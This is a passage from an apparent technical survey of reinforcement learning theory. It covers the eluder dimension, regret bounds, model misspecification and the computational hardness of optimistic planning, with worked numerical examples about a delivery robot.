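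With noisy data, the agent finds the model with the smallest squared error and keeps every model whose predictions at the visited inputs are close to that model's. Osband and Van Roy (2014), in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning and the Eluder Dimension*, require the squared differences to sum to at most β. For a list of N models and noise of size σ, they set β = 8σ² ln(N/δ), which keeps the true model in the set for the whole run with probability at least 1 − 2δ. With σ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, β is 0.79 for a thousand models and 1.34 for a million, so keeping the true model in a much larger class requires only a modest increase in β.

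Even when the class contains the true model, finding it can take very long. Suppose that one of 1,000 routes returns 1 and the others return 0, and that the class has one model for each possible winning route. Each failed trip rules out only one model, so any algorithm may need 999 trips. A learner that only had to predict the returns of randomly chosen routes could always answer 0 and be right 99.9% of the time. Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, show that realizability (the true model being in the class) is not enough for learning to act from a reasonable number of samples. Data about some inputs must also limit what the remaining models can predict about others.

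### The eluder dimension

Russo and Van Roy introduced the *eluder dimension* in 2013 to measure this. They illustrated it with a politician who keeps answering questions without revealing a position. *Bridging Lifelong and Multi-Task Representation Learning via Algorithm and Complexity Measure* (2025) repeats the illustration. In this analogy, the eluder dimension is the largest number of questions the politician can answer this way.

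Formally, an input x is *ε-dependent* on earlier inputs x₁, …, xₙ if any two functions f and g in the class that satisfy

√( Σ (f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ))² ) ≤ ε

also satisfy |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε. Otherwise x is ε-independent of them, because two functions can agree on all the earlier inputs and still disagree about x. The eluder dimension at scale ε is the length of the longest sequence in which every input is ε′-independent of its predecessors, for some fixed ε′ ≥ ε.

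For example, suppose a robot has ten speeds and its wheels slip at every speed from some unknown limit upward. The limit can be any of the ten speeds, or the wheels may never slip, so there are 11 models. The reward is the speed if the wheels grip and 0 if they slip. After each slip, an optimistic robot tries the next lower speed, because a remaining model still predicts that it is safe. If the wheels slip from speed 4 upward, the robot starts at speed 10 and slips seven times before settling on speed 3. If they slip at all speeds, it is wrong ten times, so the eluder dimension is at least 10. The dimension never exceeds the number of inputs, so it is exactly 10. A robot that tested the middle of the remaining range each time would find the limit in at most four tests.

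The unknown good route and the unknown speed limit illustrate two ways a class can have a large eluder dimension. *Understanding the Eluder Dimension* (Li, Foster and colleagues, 2021) proves that, for yes-or-no predictions, the eluder dimension is infinite only if at least one of these two patterns can occur at unlimited length.

Linear functions are much easier to learn. Suppose there are 10 aisles, and the time for a trip is the sum of the times for the aisles it uses. Ten trips with linearly independent combinations of aisles determine all the aisle times, and therefore the times of all 1,024 combinations. When the agent tolerates errors up to ε, an input that nearly repeats earlier ones can still be informative, which adds a logarithmic factor. For 10 features, with feature and parameter vectors of length at most 1, Osband and Van Roy's formula bounds the eluder dimension by 556 at ε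 = 0.01 and by 1,430 at ε = 0.000001.

### From surprises to regret

At any input, the *width* of the confidence set is the largest disagreement between two surviving models. Osband and Van Roy prove that it can exceed ε on at most

(4β/ε² + H)·d_E

steps, where d_E is the eluder dimension at scale ε. With β = 0.79, d_E = 10, H = 20 and ε = 0.1, the width exceeds 0.1 on at most 3,360 steps, however long the run. The agent can make an error of this size only on those steps, as long as the true model survives. Adding up the limits for all sizes of error, as in the Uniform-PAC argument, gives a total of order √(β·d_E·T).

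For an infinite class, β depends on how many functions it takes to approximate every function in the class to within α. If this number grows like (1/α)^d_K, then d_K is the *Kolmogorov dimension* of the class. It is typically about the number of parameters, and it measures how easily the class can overfit noisy data. The eluder dimension d_E measures how often new inputs can surprise a learner that has fitted the old ones. Since β is of order d_K up to logarithms, the regret is of order

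√(d_K·d_E·T).

This bound omits the noise level and a constant L that, as in the analysis of GP-UCRL, limits how sharply future returns can change with the next state. For bounded linear systems with n state coordinates and quadratic costs, regret is of order n²√T.

Osband and Van Roy prove the bound for posterior sampling, on average over the prior, and only outline an optimistic algorithm that would have a similar bound in each fixed environment. For functions with a bounded RKHS norm, Li and colleagues report that the eluder dimension is equivalent to the information gain.

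### Judging models by the values they predict

Predicting the next state in full is often unnecessary. A robot with a camera doesn't need to predict the pattern on a passer-by's shirt to deliver a parcel. Ayoub, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Value-Targeted Regression*, judge a model only by how well it predicts the value of the next state. Their algorithm, UCRL-VTR, repeats these steps in every episode:

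1. It finds the model in the confidence set with the highest optimal return, and computes that model's optimal policy and its value for every state.
2. It follows the policy and records, after each step, the value that this model gives to the state it has reached.
3. It fits a model to the recorded values from all episodes so far by least squares.
4. It keeps every model whose value predictions at the visited states and actions are close enough to those of the fitted model.

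In the earlier shortcut example, the robot reaches the depot (worth 10), an aisle (6) and the stairwell (0) with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, for an average value of 6.8. A model with probabilities of 20%, 80% and 0% gives the same average. As long as the values stay the same, UCRL-VTR cannot distinguish the two models, even though the robot can fall down the stairwell only under the first.

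The standard example is a *linear mixture*, in which the true transition probabilities are θ₁P₁ + … + θ_dP_d for known models P₁, …, P_d and unknown weights θ. Suppose there are two known models, one for a dry floor and one for a wet floor. For some movement, the next state is worth 10 on average under the dry model and 6 under the wet one. If the recorded values average 9, the weight of the dry model is 0.75. The same weights apply at every state, so the robot can use this result throughout the building. In practice, it combines data from many movements in a linear regression with d unknowns.

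Optimism can then take the form of a bonus for each state and action. The bonus is small when the values predicted by the d known models resemble combinations the agent has already seen. *Logarithmic Regret for Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) writes out this bonus and derives a regret bound that grows with log T when the best actions have a clear advantage.

The regret of UCRL-VTR for linear mixtures is of order d√(H³K), which doesn't depend on the number of states or actions. With d = 10 and H = 20, this bound falls below the maximum possible loss after about 2,000 episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. Ayoub and colleagues prove a lower bound of order H√(dK), which is about 14 times smaller in this example. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture Markov Decision Processes* (2020) gives less weight to noisier observations,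 which improves the upper bound by a factor of √H when d is at least H.

For general model classes, the regret is of order √(H³·d_K·d_E·K). *Uniform-PAC Guarantees for Model-Based RL with Bounded Eluder Dimension* (2023) gives the same rate and also limits the number of ε-bad episodes to order H³·d_K·d_E/ε². When both dimensions are 10, H = 20 and ε = 0.1, H³·d_K·d_E/ε² is 80 million.

In Ayoub and colleagues' experiments, value targets worked well only with optimism. When the agent instead explored by occasionally taking random actions, it did worse with value targets than with ordinary transition estimates. The game-playing system MuZero also trains its model to predict values, and it performed very well on Atari games, Go, chess and shogi without optimism, so some environments don't require deliberate exploration.

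### More general measures

The eluder dimension depends only on the class of functions, so it can be large even when the environment is easy to learn. Other measures also depend on which states the agent's policies reach. *Contextual Decision Processes with Low Bellman Rank are PAC-Learnable* (Jiang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2016) introduced the *Bellman rank*, which is the rank of a table with a row for each policy and a column for each candidate value function. Each entry is the average difference, along the policy's path, between the function's value for a state and the reward plus its value for the next state. If the rank is low, a few policies are enough to expose all the errors.

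Sun, Jiang and Krishnamurthy (2018), in *Model-based RL in Contextual Decision Processes*, applied the idea behind the Bellman rank to models and called the result the *witness rank*. The witness rank is never larger than the Bellman rank, and it is small for factored MDPs, where each part of the state depends on only a few other parts. They prove that a broad group of model-free algorithms needs exponentially more samples for these MDPs.

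The measures below are ordered roughly from narrow to general. Bilinear classes and the Bellman eluder dimension generalize the Bellman rank in different ways, so neither simply includes the other.

| Measure | Idea | What it covers | Necessary for learning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Witness rank | A few policies expose the errors of every model | Problems with small Bellman rank, factored MDPs | Not known |
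| Bilinear classes | Each error is the inner product of one vector for the policy and one for the model or value function | Problems with small Bellman or witness rank, linear mixtures | Not known |
| Bellman eluder dimension | The eluder dimension of the value errors, with distributions of states as inputs | Problems with small Bellman rank or small eluder dimension | Not known |
| Decision-estimation coefficient | The regret that a learner must accept to gain information | Any class of models | Yes, apart from the cost of estimation |

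*Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation* (2025) gives a formal definition of the Bellman eluder dimension and uses it to study learning from human feedback. The *decision-estimation coefficient* comes from Foster, Kakade and colleagues (2021), in *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making*. They start from a guess M₀ for the true model and consider a game. The learner chooses a probability distribution p over policies, and an opponent then chooses the true model M from the class. The coefficient is

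min over p, max over M, of the expected value of [regret under M − γ·D²(M, M₀)],

where D² is the squared Hellinger distance between what the two models predict the agent will observe. It is 0 when the predictions are identical and 2 when they don't overlap. The number γ is the regret that the learner is willing to accept per unit of information.

In the example with 1,000 routes, let M₀ be a model in which every route returns 0. The learner's best choice is to pick a route at random. Its expected regret is then 0.999, and it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of an observation with D² = 2. With γ = 100, the coefficient is 0.999 − 0.2, or about 0.8. It stays this large, even though γ gives information a heavy weight, because the learner can expect to gain almost no information.

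Foster and colleagues prove a lower bound on every algorithm's regret in terms of this coefficient. Their algorithm, E2D, estimates the model, solves the game for that estimate and draws a policy from p. Its regret is at most of order T·(coefficient) + γ·(total estimation error), where T is the number of rounds and the total estimation error is at most ln N for N models. For A routes whose returns are unrelated, the coefficient is of order A/γ, so the best γ gives regret of order √(AT ln N).

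The lower bound doesn't include the estimation error, so it is close to the upper bound only when that error is small. *Tight Guarantees for Interactive Decision Making with the Decision-Estimation Coefficient* (2023) improves other parts of the bounds but doesn't close this gap. Foster and Rakhlin also show that optimism can fail for general function classes even in problems with a single decision per round, so an optimistic algorithm may not efficiently learn a class that another algorithm can.

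### Why neural networks are hard

A simple nonlinear model applies a curve to a linear function, as logistic regression does. If the curve's steepest slope is r times its flattest, Osband and Van Roy's bound on the eluder dimension grows by a factor of order r². For the logistic curve with inputs between −10 and 10, r is about 5,500, so r² is about 30 million.

Bakhtiari, Ayoub and colleagues (2026), in *Eluder dimension*, prove that for logistic models the eluder dimension can grow exponentially with the length of the parameter vector, although with their constant the growth is noticeable only when the length and dimension are in the thousands. They avoid the problem by counting only surprises from models that are already close to the true one. The exponential factor then appears only in a term of the regret bound that grows like a power of the logarithm of the number of rounds. Their result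 extends to reinforcement learning but doesn't cover neural networks in general.

Many neural networks use the *ReLU* function, which is 0 for negative inputs and equal to the input for positive ones. Its slope is 0 for negative inputs, so r is infinite. *Provable Model-based Nonlinear Bandit and Reinforcement Learning* (Dong, Yang and Ma, 2022) proves that the eluder dimension of one-layer ReLU networks with d inputs is at least of order ε^−(d−1), which grows exponentially with d. Li and colleagues independently proved a similar exponential lower bound.

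In the hard example, the agent chooses a point a on the unit sphere and receives a reward of ReLU(θ·a − 0.9), where θ is an unknown unit vector. The reward is positive only if a points in almost the same direction as θ. This is true for 5% of the sphere in 3 dimensions, about 1 point in 12,500 in 10 dimensions, and about 1 in 72 million in 20 dimensions. A reward of 0 rules out only directions near the point tried, much like a failed trip in the example with 1,000 routes. Dong and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, every algorithm needs at least on the order of ε^−(d−2) trials to find a nearly optimal action, even without noise.

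Optimism can also fail when the true reward is simple. In another of their examples, the reward is a linear function θ·a of the action a, where θ is d-dimensional, so the rewards of any d linearly independent actions determine θ. But the agent's model class consists of two-layer networks, which can represent a linear function plus a narrow bump. After every trial, some model that fits the data so far has a high bump at an action the agent hasn't tried. The optimistic agent tries that action, finds no bump, and then tries the next possible location. Each trial eliminates only an exponentially small part of the class, so the agent needs exponentially many trials. An optimistic agent with a linear class would learn the reward quickly, even though both classes contain the true model.

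The regret bound gives no useful guarantee for such networks. Its proof sets ε = 1/T, where T is the number of steps, so that errors smaller than ε add at most 1 to the total regret. As Zhang (2022) points out in *Conservative Dual Policy Optimization for Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, the eluder dimension d_E is then at least of order T^(d−1) for a network with d inputs. The bound √(d_E·T) is therefore at least of order T^(d/2), which is no better than T for d = 2 and far worse for larger d. With four inputs and 10,000 steps, T^(d/2) is 100 million, but the total regret can't exceed 10,000 if each step loses at most 1.

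A larger ε helps only a little. If d_E is of order ε^(−(d−1)), the regret bound is of order εT + √(ε^(−(d−1))·T). The best choice, ε = T^(−1/(d+1)), gives a bound of order T^(d/(d+1)). This is sublinear, but with d = 20 inputs, the bound takes about 10²¹ steps to fall to a tenth of T.

These are worst cases for one-step problems, and a real robot's dynamics may contain no hidden bumps. In experiments by Curi and colleagues, optimism with neural networks solved tasks that greedy planning didn't. Foster and Rakhlin write that it is still unclear how much deliberate exploration matters in practical deep reinforcement learning.

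### Ways around the hardness

Dong and colleagues respond by aiming for a *local optimum*, a policy that no small change can noticeably improve. Their algorithm, ViOlin, requires the model to predict the return as well as its slope and curvature around the current policy. It then chooses the policy with the highest average return under its distribution over models. If a small change would improve the real return, the algorithm can detect this from an accurate slope or curvature, and the next policy is better.

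ViOlin's regret relative to approximate local optima is typically of order T^(3/4)/ε², where ε is now the tolerance for counting as a local optimum. With ε = 0.1, this bound falls below T after 100 million steps, ignoring other constants. The bound depends on the *sequential Rademacher complexity*, which measures how well the class can fit random signs on inputs chosen one after another. For two-layer networks, this complexity, unlike the eluder dimension, is polynomial in the number of inputs and the size of the weights. For reinforcement learning, the proof requires deterministic dynamics and randomized policies.

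With only a local optimum as the target, a robot may settle for a poor route if every slight variation is worse. In some problems, though, every local optimum is global, so reaching one is enough to control ordinary regret. For example, Dong and colleagues prove a bound of order T^(7/8) on ordinary regret for certain two-layer networks whose output is a concave function of the action.

Zhang's algorithm, CDPO, instead limits how far the policy follows unlikely models. It first finds the best policy under the model that best fits the data, then adjusts this policy to maximize average return over the posterior while staying close to the original. In simulations, CDPO, H-UCRL and posterior sampling all learned to swing up a pendulum, but CDPO learned faster and reached a higher return on Half-Cheetah.

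Zhang states that CDPO's Bayesian regret is at most three times the bound for PSRL. That bound contains the eluder dimension, so it is still vacuous for ReLU networks. The proof also appears to have a gap, because it includes the model's uncertainty along policies the agent never runs. In the earlier example, route A returns 0.5, and route B returns 0.8 with 30% probability and 0.3 otherwise. If CDPO's best-fitting model gives B a return of 0.3, both of its steps choose A, since B is worth only 0.45 on average. Trips along A reveal nothing about B, so CDPO can stay on A forever, while PSRL would soon try B.

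*Model-based RL with Optimistic Posterior Sampling* (2022), by Agarwal and Zhang, keeps the random draw from the posterior but gives extra weight to models that predict high returns. This allows a guarantee in each fixed environment, as in the tabular versions of optimistic posterior sampling. The algorithm, MOPS, requires a *decoupling condition*. In the version in *Unified Algorithms for RL with Decision-Estimation Coefficients* (2022), a model can overestimate the value of its own best policy only if it also makes noticeable errors on the policies of other models drawn from the same distribution. Data collected with one model's policy therefore helps to eliminate other models.

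The hidden-bump models violate this condition. Each predicts a high return in its own small region and agrees with the true model almost everywhere else, so running another model's policy rarely exposes the error. MOPS also needs exponentially many trials in the ReLU example, because that lower bound applies to every algorithm.

Newer work extends these measures mainly to other kinds of problems. *Bridging Lifelong and Multi-Task Representation Learning via Algorithm and Complexity Measure* defines an eluder dimension for sequences of tasks, and *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies an eluder dimension for policy classes. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) uses the eluder dimension for games against an adaptive opponent and calculates it for tabular and linear models.

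## What happens to regret when no model in the class is right?

The regret bounds for restricted model classes assume realizability, meaning that the class contains the true model. *No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) describes this assumption as "never true in practice". An optimistic agent can still learn a good policy when every model in the class is slightly wrong. But its regret bound usually gains a term proportional to the number of episodes, so its average regret per episode may never fall to zero.

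### Two ways to measure the error

The *misspecification* ζ is the error of the best model in the class. In the *uniform* version, some model is within ζ of the truth at every state and action. If ζ = 0.001 in total variation distance, this model's probability for any event at the next step is off by at most 0.1 percentage points.

*On the Model-Misspecification in Reinforcement Learning* (Li and Yang, 2023) requires the error to be small only on average over the states and actions that each policy visits, so the model can be badly wrong where no policy goes often. But the condition also limits the average fourth power of the error, which makes it stricter than a limit on the average error alone. If the error is 0.5 in a state that takes up one step in a million and zero elsewhere, the average error is only 0.0000005, but ζ must be at least 0.016 to satisfy the fourth-power condition.

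### Why the confidence set has to be wider

For example, a robot might predict the time of a trip by adding up the times for the aisles it uses, even though turning from one aisle into the next also takes time. Aisles 1 and 2 each take 10 seconds alone, but a trip through both takes 23. No pair of aisle times fits all three trips. The best pair is 11 and 11, which is off by 1 second on each trip, so ζ is 1 second.

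After 100 trips along aisle 1 and 100 along both aisles, times of 10 and 13 seconds fit the data perfectly. The best pair of times has squared errors totaling 200, so a confidence set that allows only for noise will eventually exclude it. The robot then expects aisle 2 alone to take 13 seconds. If another route takes 12 seconds, the robot never tries aisle 2, just as when a confidence set wrongly excludes the true model.

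To prevent this, the robot can allow an extra squared error of 1 per trip. The set then again includes the pair 11 and 11, so the shortest plausible time for aisle 2 falls to 11 seconds and the robot tries that aisle. But the total allowance grows in proportion to the number of trips, so even after 100,000 trips of each of the first two kinds, the set would still allow anything from 11 to 15 seconds for aisle 2.

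The extra width can cause a permanent loss. Suppose the robot has driven along aisle 2 many times when a new corridor opens, and it knows that the corridor takes 9.5 seconds. The set still allows times down to about 9 seconds for aisle 2, so the robot keeps using aisle 2 and loses half a second on every trip.

*Towards Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Ayoub, 2021) widens the confidence set of UCRL-VTR in the same way. UCRL-VTR evaluates models by their value predictions. If values lie between 0 and H and the best model's probabilities are off by at most ζ, its value predictions are off by at most Hζ. Over k episodes of H steps, the squared errors add up to at most kH³ζ², and Ayoub adds 8kH³ζ² to the squared error that the set allows. Spread over kH steps, this allows a typical difference of √8·Hζ between the predictions of a model in the set and those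 of the best fit. This difference doesn't depend on k, so every episode can add a fixed amount to the regret.

### The bounds side by side

*Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2019) gives a similar result for approximately linear MDPs. Its algorithm, LSVI-UCB, estimates values by linear regression on d features and adds an optimistic bonus. Li and Yang's Robust-LSVI extends this approach to errors measured on average. The table omits constants and logarithms, and its last column uses d = 10, H = 10 and ζ = 0.001.

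| Algorithm | Where the error must be small | Regret without misspecification | Extra loss per episode | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCRL-VTR, linear mixtures | Every state and action | d√(H³K) | √d·H²ζ | 0.3 |
| LSVI-UCB | Every state and action | √(d³H⁴K) | dH²ζ | 1 |
| Robust-LSVI, linear features | On average, for every policy | √(d³H⁴K) | dH²ζ | 1 |

For the two LSVI algorithms, the permanent loss is therefore about 1 per episode out of a possible 10, even though the best model's probabilities are off by at most 0.1 percentage points. The rest of the regret bound also averages 1 per episode after ten million episodes, but falls to 0.1 after a billion. Even then, the bound allows every episode to be 0.5-bad. If ζ is 0.01 or more, the bound is uninformative for any number of episodes, because dH²ζ is at least 10, the maximum loss.

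For an eluder dimension of 10, including the constants stated in Ayoub's theorem raises the permanent loss for UCRL-VTR from 0.3 to about 3.5 per episode. Most of this comes from the widened confidence set, and only 0.1 comes from the term H²ζ, which the theorem lists separately.

Results from 2026 contain similar terms. For problems with one decision per round, *Taming the Monster Every Context* (2026) adds a term proportional to the worst-case error in each round. *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* (2026) studies a greedy algorithm for environments where the agent's actions don't influence the source of randomness. The algorithm's regret bound also gains a term proportional to K when the class is wrong.

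### Why the error grows with the dimension

In the aisle example, the best pair of times is off by 1 second on every trip, but the robot's first prediction for aisle 2 is off by 3 seconds. The robot gets this prediction by subtracting the measured time for aisle 1 from the measured time for both aisles, so the errors add up. With d features, a prediction may combine d such measurements.

LSVI-UCB's bonus for an action is β/√m, where m is roughly the number of past observations that are informative about that action. To allow for misspecification, β increases by an amount of order Hζ√(kd) after k episodes, because the errors in the data can all push the regression the same way. If the data are spread evenly over d directions, m is about k/d. The bonus therefore increases by

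Hζ√(kd) / √(k/d) = dHζ.

In the example this is 0.1 per step, or 1 per episode, whether the agent has run for a thousand episodes or a million.

### Losses that no algorithm can avoid

Suppose one of a million routes returns 0.3 and the others return 0. The robot is given a random unit vector of 1,000 features for each route. In 1,000 dimensions, random vectors are nearly perpendicular, so the inner product of any two is almost certainly between −1/3 and 1/3. A linear model whose weights are 0.3 times the winning route's vector predicts 0.3 for that route and between −0.1 and 0.1 for every other route.

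So a linear model with ζ of at most 0.1 exists whichever route is best. But the features don't show which route that is, so any algorithm has to try about half a million routes on average to find it. Each failed trip loses 0.3, or three times ζ.

In *Comments on the Du-Kakade-Wang-Yang Lower Bounds* (2019), Van Roy and Dong explain that a "needle in a haystack" problem underlies an earlier proof that learning with a slightly wrong linear model can take exponentially many trials. *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (2019) shows that efficient learning is possible if the agent accepts a somewhat larger loss.

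For linear rewards and no changing state, the known upper and lower bounds on worst-case regret match up to logarithms. Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits*, attribute the lower bound to Lattimore and colleagues. With a uniform error of ζ, it is of order

d√T + √d·ζT.

Every algorithm therefore suffers a permanent loss of order √d·ζ per step in at least one such problem. *Near-optimal Representation Learning for Linear Bandits and Linear RL* (2021) proves a lower bound for approximately linear MDPs by combining about H/2 of these problems in one episode. This lower bound also contains a factor of √d, compared with d in LSVI-UCB's upper bound.

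### When errors do no lasting harm

The worst case occurs only when the model's errors hide the best action. *No-Regret Linear Bandits beyond Realizability* (Liu, Yin and Wang, 2023) instead assumes that the error for each action is at most ρ times that action's gap. With ρ = 0.1, for example, the model may be off by up to 0.02 for a route that is 0.2 worse than the best one, but it must be exactly right about the best route.

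Let r be the loss from the chosen action. The best linear model predicts a gap g for this action and can underestimate the loss by at most ρr, so

r ≤ g + ρr, and therefore r ≤ g/(1 − ρ).

The usual optimism proof bounds g, so the errors multiply the regret bound by at most 1/(1 − ρ), or about 1.11 for ρ = 0.1, and regret remains of order √T. This holds for LinUCB, the standard optimistic algorithm for linear rewards, without widening its confidence set further.

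However, the theorem requires a very small ρ. Liu, Yin and Wang point out that 1/√(ln T) is still 0.19 after a trillion steps, but their condition also divides this by 8d. With d = 10 features and the other constants set to 1, ρ must be below about 0.0025. For a route that is 0.2 worse than the best one, the model can be off by only 0.0005.

Liu, Yin and Wang conjectured that another algorithm could handle any ρ below 1. Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues disproved this by showing that the limit is of order 1/√d, ignoring logarithms. The million routes illustrate the problem, because the model's error is at most a third of the gap for each losing route and zero for the winner. Algorithms from Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues and from Liu, Qiao and colleagues reach √T regret for ρ up to order 1/√d, however long the run.

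Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues also obtain √T regret for MDPs if the total error along each policy's path is at most ρ times that policy's loss, where ρ can be up to order 1/(dH), ignoring logarithmic factors. The environment may therefore be far from linear in regions that only poor policies visit.

Predictions can also be badly wrong and still rank the actions correctly. In *Bad Values but Good Behavior* (2024), Banerjee and Gopalan consider two actions that return 20 and 18. The model class predicts 3θ for the first and θ for the second, so even the best θ is off by 8.5 on both. But a least-squares fit always puts θ between 6.7 and 18, depending on how often the agent has tried each action. Since 3θ is larger than θ whenever θ is positive, the agent always chooses the better action.

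If the returns were 18 and 20 instead, the agent would still choose the first action and lose 2 every time. Whether the errors are harmless depends on the true returns, which designers don't know in advance. Banerjee and Gopalan prove √T regret for LinUCB, and for an algorithm that occasionally takes random actions, when the least-squares fit ranks the best action first for every possible mix of trials. The estimated values may still be wrong under this condition. For example, an agent that only takes the action that returns 20 will estimate the other action's return at 6.7 instead of 18.

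Changing the objective can also reduce the effect of misspecification. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) subtracts a penalty from the reward when the agent's policy departs from a reference policy, a method often used to train language models from human feedback. The optimal policy then changes smoothly with the predicted values, so a small error in those values shifts the agent only slightly from the optimum, and the resulting loss is proportional to the square of the error.

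Hong and colleagues' regret bound has a permanent term of order ηH³ζ² per episode, where a larger η means a weaker penalty and ζ is now the error in predicted values. With H = 10, η = 1 and ζ = 0.01, ηH³ζ² is 0.1. This is not directly comparable with the losses in the table, because they measure regret against the best policy under the penalized objective.

### When ζ is unknown

Designers rarely know ζ. A guess that is too low may exclude every useful model from the confidence set, and one that is too high makes the agent explore more than it needs to. Li and Yang start with a guess of 1 and halve it each round. With a guess of g, the agent runs for 1/g² episodes, then compares its average return with the previous round's. If the two averages differ by more than a set multiple of g, the agent uses the previous round's policies for the remaining episodes.

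As long as the guess is at least ζ, each round's average return is close to the optimum, so consecutive rounds have similar returns. If ζ = 0.001, the last guess above it is 1/512, and the agent completes that round after about 350,000 episodes. The next guess is too low, so the agent may lose its optimism and do worse, but comparing its average return with the previous round's detects any large drop. The regret bound is of the same order as when ζ is known. Hong and colleagues suggest a similar method for their algorithms.

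A large change in returns is evidence that the guess was too low and therefore that the class is wrong. Similar returns don't show that the class is right, because its errors may not have affected the returns.

Prediction errors can give more direct evidence, but only if the agent has tried enough different actions. In the aisle example, times of 10 seconds for aisle 1 and 13 for aisle 2 perfectly fit the trips along aisle 1 and along both aisles, so the robot can't tell from those trips that the class is wrong. Once it has also driven along aisle 2 alone, no pair of times fits all three kinds of trip. If trip times have a standard deviation of 5 seconds, the average of 100 trips of each kind has a standard error of 0.5 seconds. The averages for the two single aisles add up to about 20 seconds, compared with 23 for both together, and noise can't explain a difference that large.

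An agent that detects such a misfit can switch to a method that doesn't rely on the class. Liu, Yin and Wang describe a 2017 algorithm by Ghosh and colleagues that tests whether rewards are linear. If they aren't, it learns about each of the A actions separately, with regret of order √(AT). This works only where such a test is possible. It isn't possible with the million routes, because every trip returns 0 until the robot happens to find the winner, and a linear model with all its weights at zero predicts those trips perfectly.

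## Can the optimistic plan be computed?

An optimistic agent has to find the policy and the model in its confidence set that together give the highest predicted return. Regret proofs usually assume that it finds them every time it plans. For tabular models, this is almost as fast as ordinary planning. For many larger model classes, nobody knows an efficient method, and for some the problem is NP-hard.

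### Why tables are easy

With 20 states and 4 actions there are about a trillion policies and infinitely many models, so the agent can't try every combination. UCRL2 doesn't have to, because its confidence set limits each state and action separately. Assuming that a shortcut works well doesn't restrict what the planner may assume about any other aisle. Extended value iteration can therefore pick the most favorable probabilities for one state and action at a time, and the choices always form a model in the confidence set.

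This fails when one unknown number affects several states. Suppose a lift moves at random between two floors, and θ is the probability that it is downstairs when the robot needs it. A delivery succeeds only if the lift is downstairs for the robot's trip up and upstairs for its trip back, which happens with probability θ(1 − θ). The data put θ between 0.2 and 0.8.

| How the planner chooses θ | θ going up | θ coming back | Predicted success |
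|---|---|---|---|
| One value for the whole trip | 0.5 | 0.5 | 25% |
| A separate value at each step | 0.8 | 0.2 | 64% |

Dynamic programming gives the second answer, which is not correct under any model in the set. It is still optimistic, since it is higher than the true success rate, but it makes the robot explore more than necessary. If the stairs succeed 40% of the time, the exact optimistic plan uses them from now on. The step-by-step planner prefers the lift until it has observed the lift about 105 times, assuming that it finds the lift downstairs half the time and uses the 95% Hoeffding interval.

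To find the exact answer, the planner has to choose one θ for the whole trip. If θ is a single number, the planner could solve the planning problem for 100 values and keep the best. With ten unknown numbers, a grid of 100 values for each would contain 10²⁰ planning problems. A cleverer search may stop at a peak that isn't the highest, because the return of a fixed policy over 20 steps can be a polynomial of degree 20 in the unknowns, with many separate peaks.

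In *Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning using Linearly Combined Model Ensembles*, Modi, Jiang and colleagues (2019) met this difficulty with linear mixtures of known simulators. Their data rule out weights through simple linear inequalities, but they knew of no efficient way to find the most optimistic weights, even with finitely many states. They assumed an *oracle*, a subroutine that returns the answer in one call, and did not prove that the problem is hard.

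### What the hardness results prove

In *Exponential Family Model-Based Reinforcement Learning via Score Matching*, Li, Li and colleagues (2021) study a broad class of nonlinear models. They can fit the model with a single regression, but they assume an oracle for the optimistic plan. They note that finding this plan is *NP-hard* in the worst case, even for an agent that can plan perfectly in any single known model, citing work by Dani, Hayes and Kakade on linear rewards with no changing state. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would also give polynomial-time algorithms for a large family of other problems, including many in scheduling and packing, for which none is known.

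The difficulty in the linear case comes from the set of actions. If the list of actions is short, the robot can score each one. Suppose instead that it chooses 50 motor settings between −1 and 1, and the reward is a linear function of them with unknown coefficients. If the confidence set is an ellipsoid, the optimistic reward of an action is its estimated reward plus a multiple of its uncertainty. This sum is a convex function of the settings, so its maximum lies at a corner, where every setting is −1 or 1. There are 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, corners, which is too many to score one by one.

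Jiang and colleagues designed the optimistic algorithm OLIVE for problems with a low Bellman rank. Dann, Agarwal and colleagues (2018), in *On Oracle-Efficient PAC RL with Rich Observations*, prove that the optimization OLIVE performs in each round is NP-hard even for MDPs small enough to list in a table. OLIVE looks for the policy and value function with the highest predicted return among those whose prediction errors average zero on each earlier batch of data. An overestimate in one state can cancel an underestimate in another, so OLIVE can't treat states separately as UCRL2 does.

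Therefore, unless P = NP, no one can implement OLIVE with a polynomial number of calls to standard routines for classification, linear programming and least squares. All three routines run in polynomial time on tabular problems, so such an implementation would solve an NP-hard problem in polynomial time. The theorem applies only to OLIVE, and other algorithms can still solve tabular problems efficiently. Dann and colleagues also give an algorithm, VALOR, that needs only two of these routines when there are few hidden states and the transitions between them are deterministic. It avoids the joint search by estimating future values first and then optimizing the policy against them. But the bound on the data it needs is very large, about 10¹⁹ episodes for 10 hidden states per step, 4 actions, 20 steps and a tolerance of 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms.

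Sometimes learning is computationally hard for any algorithm. A fast learning algorithm could also plan for a known environment by training in a simulation of it, so learning must be NP-hard wherever planning is. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) makes this argument for linear problems in which each action has a range of possible outcome distributions and the agent prepares for the worst. Several natural versions of these problems are NP-hard, for example when the actions form a convex shape with edges and corners.

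For MDPs whose optimal values are linear in a few known features, a polynomial number of samples is enough to find a good policy. But Kane, Liu, Lovett and Mahajan showed in 2022 that no algorithm can find one in polynomial time unless NP = RP, which would mean that randomized algorithms can solve NP-hard problems efficiently. Problems with hidden states can be harder still. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* notes that planning in them is PSPACE-complete even when the agent knows every probability.

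### What a bound with an oracle promises

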